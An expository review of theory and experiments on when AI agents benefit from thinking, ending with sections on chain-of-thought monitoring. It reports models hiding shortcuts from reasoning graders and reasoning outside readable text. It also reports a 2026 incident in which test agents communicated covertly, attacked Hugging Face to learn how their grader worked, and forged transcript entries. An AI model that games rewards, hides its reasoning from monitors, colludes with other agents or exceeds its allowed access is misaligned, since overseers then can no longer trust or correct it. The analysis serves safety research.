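More generally, policy iteration replaces an outward action with a thought only if

γ v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

Here v(s, τ) is the expected discounted reward from state s if the agent continues in thought state τ, and τ′ is the thought state it would reach by thinking. Thinking is worthwhile when it moves the agent to a better policy that it already contains and the improvement exceeds the reward lost to one step of delay. An agent that would behave equally badly in every thought state gains nothing by thinking. The agent should stop thinking when another thought would add less expected reward than the delay would remove, as in theories of the value of computation.

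Thinking can also help an untrained agent find a reward. Suppose the agent has at least a 1% chance of reaching its goal in its first thought state and at least a 20% chance in its second. If thinking has at least a 10% chance of moving it from the first to the second, its chance of success by that route is at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Hanna and Corrado prove that such an improvement lowers an upper limit on how hard the task is to learn.

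### Sums with the working supplied

The theory predicts that reinforcement learning will produce thinking in language models only when a change of thought state already makes them more accurate. Hanna and Corrado tested whether such a change improved accuracy in 11 openly available models, using sums of five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt contained only the sum, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. The other also included the working up to the last addition, 20018 + 6850, which the model had to complete. Each model received 1,000 prompts of each kind, and all 11 were more accurate with the working.

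To see how much delay such an improvement is worth, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and that each step of thinking multiplies its value by 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B got 5.06% of the sums right without the working and 96.10% with it. Thinking for n steps therefore beats answering at once if

0.9ⁿ × 0.961 > 0.0506

This holds for up to 27 steps. The left-hand side is 0.0559 after 27 steps and 0.0503 after 28. The same calculation gives different limits for other models.

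| Model | Accuracy without the working | Accuracy with the working | Most steps worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.80% | 36.50% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.06% | 96.10% | 27 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.30% | 28.50% | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90% | 95.20% | 44 |

The limit on thinking steps depends on the ratio between the model's accuracy with working and its accuracy without it, rather than the difference. Tulu-2-7B was wrong most of the time even when it wrote out its working, but its limit was still 43 steps because its immediate answers were almost never right.

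The limit also depends on how the modeller counts time. The working in the example contains 38 digits, so if each digit counted as a step, Qwen2.5-7B would do better by guessing. Hanna and Corrado use the same discount for thoughts and outward actions, but they note that a modeller could discount quick thoughts less. If a thought took a tenth as long as an outward action, its discount would be 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.99, and Qwen2.5-7B could take up to 279 steps and still do better than by guessing.

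The experimenters supplied correct partial sums, doing three of the four additions for the model. The test therefore shows how much a better thought state helps a model, but not whether the model can reach that state. Hanna and Corrado did not train these models to produce the partial sums, but they predict that reinforcement learning would have a starting point for doing so.

### Learning to think in a small grid

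Their other experiment did include learning. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can also output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a network to imitate a player that wandered between two opposite corners. The player headed for the bottom right whenever it output A and for the top left whenever it output B. At each step, it had a 25% chance of picking a new letter. The network's choices depend on everything it has done so far, including the letters, so outputting a letter can change where it goes next.

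The agent then had to learn a new task by trial and error: visit the bottom right and then the top left, with a reward only at the end. Hanna and Corrado compared four agents, with and without the earlier training and with and without the letters. The two untrained agents never learned the task. Of the two trained agents, the one with letters learned much faster. At first, about 30% of its steps were thoughts, but this share fell and settled near 15%. The shortest successful trip takes about 14 steps, so 15% is roughly two thoughts per trip. When the researchers watched a trained agent, it output A, went to the bottom right, output B and went to the top left.

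Surprisingly, the agent without letters still learned, because ordinary moves could do the same job as the letters. Two or three moves down in a row made the network likely to keep moving the agent toward the bottom right, much as the letter A did. The agent learned more slowly because these sequences were harder to discover than a single letter. The same move changed both its position and its later choices, so it could steer itself without a separate set of thought actions.

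The result fits the theory, since thinking helped only the agent that already had useful behaviour for thinking to trigger. But Hanna and Corrado designed the earlier training so that the letters would trigger that behaviour, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It doesn't show where useful thought states would come from in other agents, such as robots.

### How to think and when

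An agent can also think by simulating moves before it acts. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gave agents a learned model of their environment and actions for using it. Before every real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each step, it picks a move to simulate and decides whether to continue from the imagined result or return to the present. It sees a summary of what it has tried, including the best and the average predicted return for each move.

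Chung and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. After 50 million frames of practice, the agent solved 94.5% of puzzles, while an agent with the same learning method but no imagined moves solved 56.7%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the imagined moves well, because the second agent also lacked a model of the puzzle. But the first agent learned to plan without a hand-written search procedure. Apart from an extra reward for finding promising plans, which made little difference, only real moves earned reward.

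Thinker learns how to think but not when, as Hanna and Corrado point out. The agent always takes 19 imagined steps, even when the right move is obvious. Chung and colleagues also set the discount so that all 20 steps together count as one, which means that thinking doesn't reduce the value of later rewards. (Mesnage (2024), in *Thinking as an Action*, describes an agent for the video game Minetest that can choose thinking as freely as moving or jumping.)

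Language-model agents can also learn when to think. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player has to survive, gather materials and eventually mine diamonds. At each step, the model can either write a new plan before acting or act and keep its old plan.

Paglieri and colleagues first told a model with 70 billion parameters how often to plan. It did best when it planned at intermediate frequencies, rather than before every action or never. In a second task, exploring a network of paths, the model doubled back most often when it planned at every step. They attribute this to instability, because an agent that keeps replanning may never finish anything. Theories of metareasoning don't usually include harm from replanning too often.

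Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then practised the game by reinforcement learning.

The results resemble what Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts. Without the imitation stage, a model free to plan learned less well than one that only acted, which suggests its plans didn't yet lead to better behaviour. After imitation, the planner did better. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the length of plans more heavily, the agents wrote fewer of them and lost little reward, much as the agent in the corridor stopped thinking once it had learned the way. The trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 against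 0.379, while generating 85% fewer tokens.

### When the world doesn't wait

Sokoban and Crafter both pause while the agent thinks, as does the environment in a thought MDP. Hanna and Corrado acknowledge that this would be a problem for driving and suggest that a better model might let the agent think and act at the same time. Ramstedt and Pal had already designed a learning method for agents that do this. It outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, then the leading method for continuous control, both with and without the pause.

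Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, identified three sources of loss for a slow agent compared with one that acts perfectly at every moment. The first is having to learn, as it would in any environment. The second is inaction, because the agent takes a default action, such as pressing no button, while it is choosing. The third is delay, because the situation it was responding to has changed by the time it acts.

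An agent that finishes one choice before starting the next may keep losing through inaction forever, no matter how much it learns. Riemer and colleagues address this by running many copies of the agent with staggered starts. If a network takes a second to choose an action and a game runs at 60 frames per second, about 60 copies can together supply an action for every frame.

Each action is still a second out of date, and extra copies can't fix that. In the worst case, the loss from delay grows with

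1 − pⁿ

where n is the number of steps that pass during thinking and p measures how predictable each step is. If p is 0.95, this comes to about 0.10 for two steps and 0.40 for ten. If the world is perfectly predictable, p is 1 and delay does no harm.

In Tetris, large networks that made one choice at a time did no better than random play, while the staggered versions kept scoring. Staggered agents also beat the human benchmark in Krull, a fairly predictable Atari game, despite considerable delay. They struggled in Boxing, where the opponent's moves are hard to predict. These networks take about the same time over every choice, so the experiments measure how much thinking time hurts performance but don't let the agent control how long it thinks.

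A designer can also save time by using a smaller model or less precise arithmetic, though both make mistakes more likely. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in a stock-trading simulation. A model with 14 billion parameters earned a daily return of 17.20% when it took 1,302 milliseconds per decision. With coarser arithmetic, it took 713 milliseconds and earned 26.52%. Even coarser arithmetic cut the time to 623 milliseconds, but the return fell to 12.93%. A model half the size was much faster but lost money.

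In the fighting game Street Fighter, by contrast, a model with 3 billion parameters did best, taking 195 milliseconds. A smaller one took 142 milliseconds and did worse, partly because the game accepts only about five actions per second, so the extra speed helped little. The trading figures come from two companies' shares on a single day, and the simulation worsens each trader's price linearly with delay. The designers therefore decided how much speed would matter. Real markets are likely to have a best compromise between speed and quality too, but the simulation's other results are unlikely to carry over.

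### Agents that reason under time pressure

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in three games that keep running while the model reasons: a game about crossing a busy road, Snake, and Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Time in the games is again measured by the number of tokens the model generates.

A planning agent, which could reason for any length of time, scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced one step every 32,000 tokens. When the game advanced every 4,000 tokens, the agent scored 0.05 because it kept carrying out plans for situations that had passed. The faster pace did not affect a reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

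Wen and colleagues then ran a planner and a reactive model side by side and let the reactive model read the planner's unfinished reasoning. The score of this combination, which they call AgileThinker, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the clock sped up and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder. It also performed best when they replaced the token clock with a real one, although they allowed six minutes per game step, which is very slow for Snake. The designer, not the agent, decides how to divide each step between planning and reacting, and the best division varied from game to game.

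Schneider and colleagues let the agent learn the division for itself. They had found that training with the world paused left a small model almost helpless in real time. They changed its training in three ways:

- They trained it in games that didn't wait.
- They inserted each new view of the game into the model's reasoning as it appeared, so that the model could change its mind halfway through a thought.
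- They began with a slow clock of 1,600 tokens per game step and gradually sped it up.

On familiar versions of Snake at the fastest speed, 50 tokens per step, the model scored 0.02 after the paused training. Training in real time raised the score to 0.55, adding new views mid-thought raised it to 0.60, and the gradual schedule raised it to 0.85. The mid-thought views helped far more at 200 tokens per step, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94, presumably because the model had time to use them.

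The researchers also examined failures in a version of Frogger the agents hadn't practised, in which a frog must cross a road and return. The table compares the researchers' agent with one trained in a paused world and one that had to act within a fixed token budget.

| Training | Tokens per game step | Lost by failing to act in time | Lost by a bad move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World paused | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
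| World paused | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed budget | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Real time, with all three changes | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Real time, with all three changes | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent from the paused world never made a bad move, but at the fastest speed a car always hit it while it was still reasoning. The agent with the fixed budget always moved in time, but its moves were usually bad. Only the third agent weighed the risk of being hit while thinking against the risk of moving badly, and it sometimes stayed put to think even though a car might come. It had no advantage when there was plenty of time.

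This is the most direct evidence that an agent can learn when to think in an environment that keeps changing while it thinks. But the experiments tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, in two simple games, and measured time in tokens instead of seconds. The method also requires slowing the environment down at the start of training, which Schneider and colleagues admit is impossible outside a simulation.

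### Thinking instead of looking

Too much thinking can do harm even when the environment stays the same while the agent thinks. A programmer who wants to know why a test fails can reason about the code or run the test, and after a certain point more reasoning is just guesswork. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this problem in language-model agents that fix real software bugs. They describe three kinds of failure. Some agents kept extending their plans without carrying them out. Others issued several commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others stopped early because they concluded, without checking, that the job was finished or hopeless.

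The researchers had a language model read about 4,000 records of such attempts and score each from 0 to 10 for overthinking. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20. Models trained to reason averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Each extra point was associated with about 8 fewer repairs per 100 problems among the reasoning models and about 16 fewer among the others.

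That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that gives up early gets a higher score and also leaves the fault unrepaired, so the score partly measures failure. A hard problem could also cause both endless planning and failure, without the planning causing the failure.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model thought for a long time. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher at low reasoning effort than at high effort, 2.8 against 2.4, and it repaired fewer faults, 21.0% against 29.1%. The score measures how much a model relies on imagined results when real ones are available. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score repaired 27.3% of the faults for $800, compared with 29.1% for $1,400 in one run at high effort. A built-in format for using software tools helped more, raising the high-effort result from 29.1% to 47.7%, although Cuadron and colleagues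 doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain.

Hanna and Corrado's condition suggests why more thinking often fails here. Thinking can move an agent only to a policy it already contains. If the right repair depends on an error message the agent hasn't seen, the agent has to run the test.

### Rewarded thoughts in the brain

All the artificial agents above learn to think because their outward actions later bring reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that in the human brain, reward selects thoughts and plans as well as movements. In his account, the cortex produces a thought, such as a plan, a memory or an idea. Other circuits predict what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or pain, and regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem use these predictions to evaluate the thought. If the evaluation is positive, the thought persists and can begin to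 direct the muscles. Otherwise, the brain replaces it with another.

On this view, a man who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café is comparing the two. Byrnes presents the theory as his own opinion, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. Recordings from rats give it some support, since a rat at a fork in a maze appears to imagine each path in turn. But the recordings don't show that reward decides between the two thoughts as he describes.

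If Byrnes is right, thought MDPs describe people inaccurately in two ways. A thought MDP gives every thought a reward of 0, but in his account the brain can reward a plan as soon as it looks promising. A person might then return to a pleasant plan repeatedly without ever carrying it out. Thoughts can also affect the body without any decision to act. Someone who imagines kittens shivering in the rain may begin to cry, which other people can see.

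## What built and deployed systems show

In a game of Snake or a five-by-five grid, the environment can affect an agent only through the channels its programmers wrote. Physical devices can also receive inputs that their designers didn't plan for. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that was supposed to generate its own signal but instead picked one up from the air.

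### The evolved radio

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell used ten transistors, no capacitors, and a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in any pattern. A computer searched for a good pattern by artificial evolution. It set up each candidate circuit on the board, measured and scored its output, and bred new candidates from those that scored well.

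One part of the score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. The other rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate and the search needed somewhere to start. The computer took 20 readings of each circuit over 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

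The circuits depended on their surroundings in other ways. In earlier experiments, some had stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they were using it as a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

An oscillator needs power but no input signal, so in theory the PCs could not affect it. The radio, a real case unlike the anvil, contradicts the assumption that the world affects a system only through what the system observes. A defender of the standard model could add radio waves to the circuit's list of observations, but only after discovering that they mattered. Bird and Layzell argue that nobody could practically discover this in simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which influences to include. When they simulated the successful oscillators, with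 all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

The radio resulted from both the leak and the scoring. Because the score rewarded amplified noise, the search could gain by exploiting the leak. Like the thermostat, the circuit passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency only when considered together with the process that produced it.

### Where a language-model agent begins and ends

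*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent built on a language model into three main parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The runtime builds the model's prompts, stores its memory, enforces permissions, and controls when to try again or stop. The tools carry out operations such as searching the web or running code.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a train to Leeds for under £40. The runtime sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model writes a search query, and the runtime runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. After ten failed searches, the runtime stops and tells the user that there are no cheap trains.

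Whether the agent gave up depends on where we draw its boundary:

- **Around the model.** Its observations are the text it receives, and its actions are the text it produces. The runtime is part of the environment, so the environment ended the search.
- **Around the model and its runtime.** The agent observes search results and acts by searching. Its stored notes are part of its mind, and the agent itself gave up.
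- **Around the whole deployment.** The agent now includes the tools, any monitoring programs and the staff who supervise them. It deals only with the outside world, such as the passenger and the railway company.

All three descriptions can be accurate, since agency depends on the frame. But the choice of description affects what a developer does next. If the runtime had cut off half the timetable before passing it to the model, a developer who treated the model as the whole agent might retrain it to search better, even though the fault was in the runtime.

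Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. This favours drawing the boundary around the model, because a model can request another search from its runtime but normally can't change the limit that stops it after ten. The reasoning holds only if the model can't tamper with the runtime.

### Three ways to divide control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* uses "Cartesian" for the line between a language model and its runtime, the software that turns the model's predictions into actions. Most people would consider both to be parts of the agent. The paper contrasts this arrangement with the brain. Animals evolved to control their behaviour, and prediction developed because it improved that control, whereas language models learn to predict text before engineers add the runtime. The parts of a brain also exchange signals constantly, but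 a model can take account of how many searches it has left only if the runtime writes the number into its prompt.

The paper describes three ways forward, which differ in where control lies.

| Design | Where control lies | Main advantages | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | Models can plan, forecast and check work without acting independently | Models give bad or manipulative advice, or people rely on it too much |
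| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and the runtime | Developers can build them quickly, add tools and inspect what passes between the parts | Small changes to the runtime alter behaviour, and errors build up over long tasks |
| Integrated agents | Mostly in the learned system | They may adapt better to feedback and depend less on details of the runtime | People find them harder to inspect and constrain |

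There is a good case for keeping a strong boundary between model and runtime. Human writing records how people break up tasks and correct mistakes, so a model trained on text starts with skills that would take a long time to learn by trial and error. Tools can do what the model does unreliably. For example, the model can write a program for an ordinary computer to run. Everything that passes between the model and the runtime is text in a known format, so without retraining the model, developers can record it, block certain requests and limit how often the agent acts. With bounded services, people also keep the authority to act for themselves.

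A strong boundary also has disadvantages. The model can't use information its designers didn't think to put in the prompt, and small changes in the prompt or the memory format can change what it does. In Cuadron and colleagues' tests, o1 did better with a built-in tool format, which may be an example of this. A model can therefore look less capable than it is until someone improves its runtime, which makes its risks harder to judge in advance.

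Integrated agents might avoid some of these problems, but they are harder to build. They need varied experience of acting in realistic environments, which is expensive to collect. Developers would also have fewer points at which to intervene.

The paper bases its argument on how these systems are built and includes no experiment comparing the three designs. It does not say which will prove most robust, but it predicts that control will move into the model. As developers train models on whole tasks that involve tools, the models learn their own ways of choosing tools, stopping and recovering from errors. The runtime would still limit what an agent can do, but the model would increasingly determine how the agent responds to those limits, including whether it tries to get around them.

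### What happens to a written thought

Suppose an agent has to fix a program so that it passes a test, and its model writes, "I could just return the value the test expects." This sentence is a thought about a shortcut, and the agent has not yet changed the program.

The model outputs the sentence, and the runtime stores it as text. The sentence then becomes input, because the model's next words depend on the words before them. If the runtime keeps the reasoning, the sentence can also influence much later steps. If the boundary encloses only the model, writing the sentence is an outward action and reading it back is an observation. If it also encloses the runtime, the whole process is internal, and the sentence is a thought action of the kind Hanna and Corrado describe.

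The thought MDP no longer fits once an engineer or a monitoring program reads a written thought and stops the run because of it. It also does not fit if the developer grades the reasoning during training, because the grade gives the thought a reward of its own. The grade then changes the model, and therefore how every later copy of it reasons.

Thoughts that leak in this way can be useful to overseers. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used the language model GPT-4o to read the reasoning, or "chain of thought", of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They report that this can detect cheating far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs. When they also made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, light training made the models more capable and better behaved. But with enough of this training, models learn to hide their intentions, as Zvi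 Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on the final output and never on the evidence they use to catch misbehaviour.

### An accidental penalty on reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

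During training, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, using terms related to hacking 61% less often. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned and would have left about 46 of the 126 unmentioned, so the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect how much the model wrote about shortcuts or which words it used, rather than how many it disclosed.

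We should expect this if training treats reasoning as an action. Suppose an honest repair passes the test 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes. Passing earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward for the result | Penalty for the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
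| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model earns the most reward by taking a shortcut without writing about it. Training makes whatever earns more reward more common, so silent shortcuts spread. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, just as the evolved circuit became a radio without a plan. The penalty would work if the model had to write about a shortcut before taking it, because honest repairs would then earn more.

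Such a penalty might be safe for a model that is bad at finding shortcuts without writing about them. In the example, honest repairs would still earn the most if such attempts succeeded less than 60% of the time. The penalty therefore works best on models that need to reason in writing, and gets riskier as they need it less.

Google's evidence that the penalty caused the change is fairly good. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the grader, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. But the run was small and unconnected with any model Google released, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. Counting hacking terms could also miss places where the model discussed its shortcuts in other words. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation,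 discusses a model whose reasoning used more private shorthand, such as "vantage" and "marinade", as training went on.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more without it than its earlier model Sol could, and has more control over what it writes. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning is "progressively diminishing". A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) says that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence.

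Reasoning that stays inside the model fits the standard agent-environment model better, because it produces no text that anyone can read and respond to before the agent acts. The lack of text also makes the agent harder for people to oversee.

### Agents that investigated their own grading

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, some of the agents acted outside their test environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation of this incident by METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

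OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. The agents soon worked out what answers to submit. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check the transcripts of their work to see whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. They spent much of their effort looking for ways to deceive or tamper with this grader, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

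The agents had a detailed model of their own evaluation, but they wrongly believed that it checked the transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test did not, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it had worked out.

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which all appeared to be small tests. Agents produced some of these entries by altering part of the software that ran their tools, so that the transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, that software was part of the environment only while the agents couldn't change it.

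Surprisingly, the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcripts could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so the agents may have learned to ignore the chance that graders would read it. This explanation would fit Google's result, but nobody has tested it on these agents.

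### Which assumptions failed

The assumption that thinking uses no resources was false for these agents, because each had a limited budget. Agents with little left were more willing to try experiments that might ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the newer agent was a successor, though the first agent hadn't built it.

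Events also changed the agents directly, without going through their observations. Sometimes an agent's working environment reset, which could return its memory to an earlier state. Messages it had left for other agents survived, so part of what it knew was safer in those messages than in its own memory. Like the man planning for his own judgement after four drinks, such an agent has to allow for changes in how much it will know.

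One agent tried to trigger a reset, despite a warning that it might lose its remaining budget, and its run ended immediately afterwards. The other agents noticed that it had stopped replying and became more cautious. In another experiment, a coordinating agent told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Unlike Yudkowsky's robot with the anvil, these agents could predict that an action might end their own activity. They had presumably learned this from human writing or other agents' messages, and didn't need to have experienced it themselves.

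The agents reasoned at length about their transcripts, budgets and likely grades, so the assumption that an agent need not appear in its own model also failed. An MDP defines the reward function as something the agent cannot change, but in a real test the reward comes from a program that an agent may try to find and alter. METR saw no sign that the agents found a general way to fool the grader during the period it studied.

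The incident is weaker evidence about whether thoughts affect the world only through actions, because the messages, the tampering and the attack were all outward actions that a modeller could include in an ordinary MDP. The designers' mistake was to expect far fewer possible actions. The same is true of the shared service, which the designers had provided for one purpose and the agents used for another, much as Layzell's circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial.

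The case also supports both sides of the argument about keeping a strong boundary around the model. The restrictions on what the agents could reach failed, but the runtime had recorded most of what they wrote and did, so METR could study about 1,300 transcripts and reconstruct much of what happened.

### How often and why

The figures from this incident don't show how often agents behave this way. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack, but METR's transcripts come almost entirely from agents that had found the board, so the calculation leaves out the many thousands that never did. The 700 attackers also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages, gave each other tasks and were mostly copies of the same model.

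METR's investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July. It did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the incident was probably not entirely isolated, but this does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

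The cause is also uncertain. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, and the paper they had read gave them a reason to worry about their transcripts. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to collaborate might explain why they accepted tasks from one another. METR can't separate these influences because they occurred together and nobody reran the incident with any of them removed.

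The agents' written reasons are limited evidence of their motives. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The classifiers found that 97 expressed interest in the grader, 89 in finding a solution to their task and 21 in helping other agents, and many expressed more than one motive. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. The model that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. More generally, Schoen points out that the reason a model writes down for an action often fits several explanations that can't all be true.

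Experiments can better separate causes. The Alignment Forum post *Why do models task game* studies cheating across many situations and models. It reports that for one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earns points causally affect whether the model cheats. This suggests that the OpenAI agents' false beliefs about their grader could have mattered, though it doesn't show that they did.

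It is harder to establish why training produces such tendencies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several ways of training models. The paper states that discussion of how such traits spread still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.
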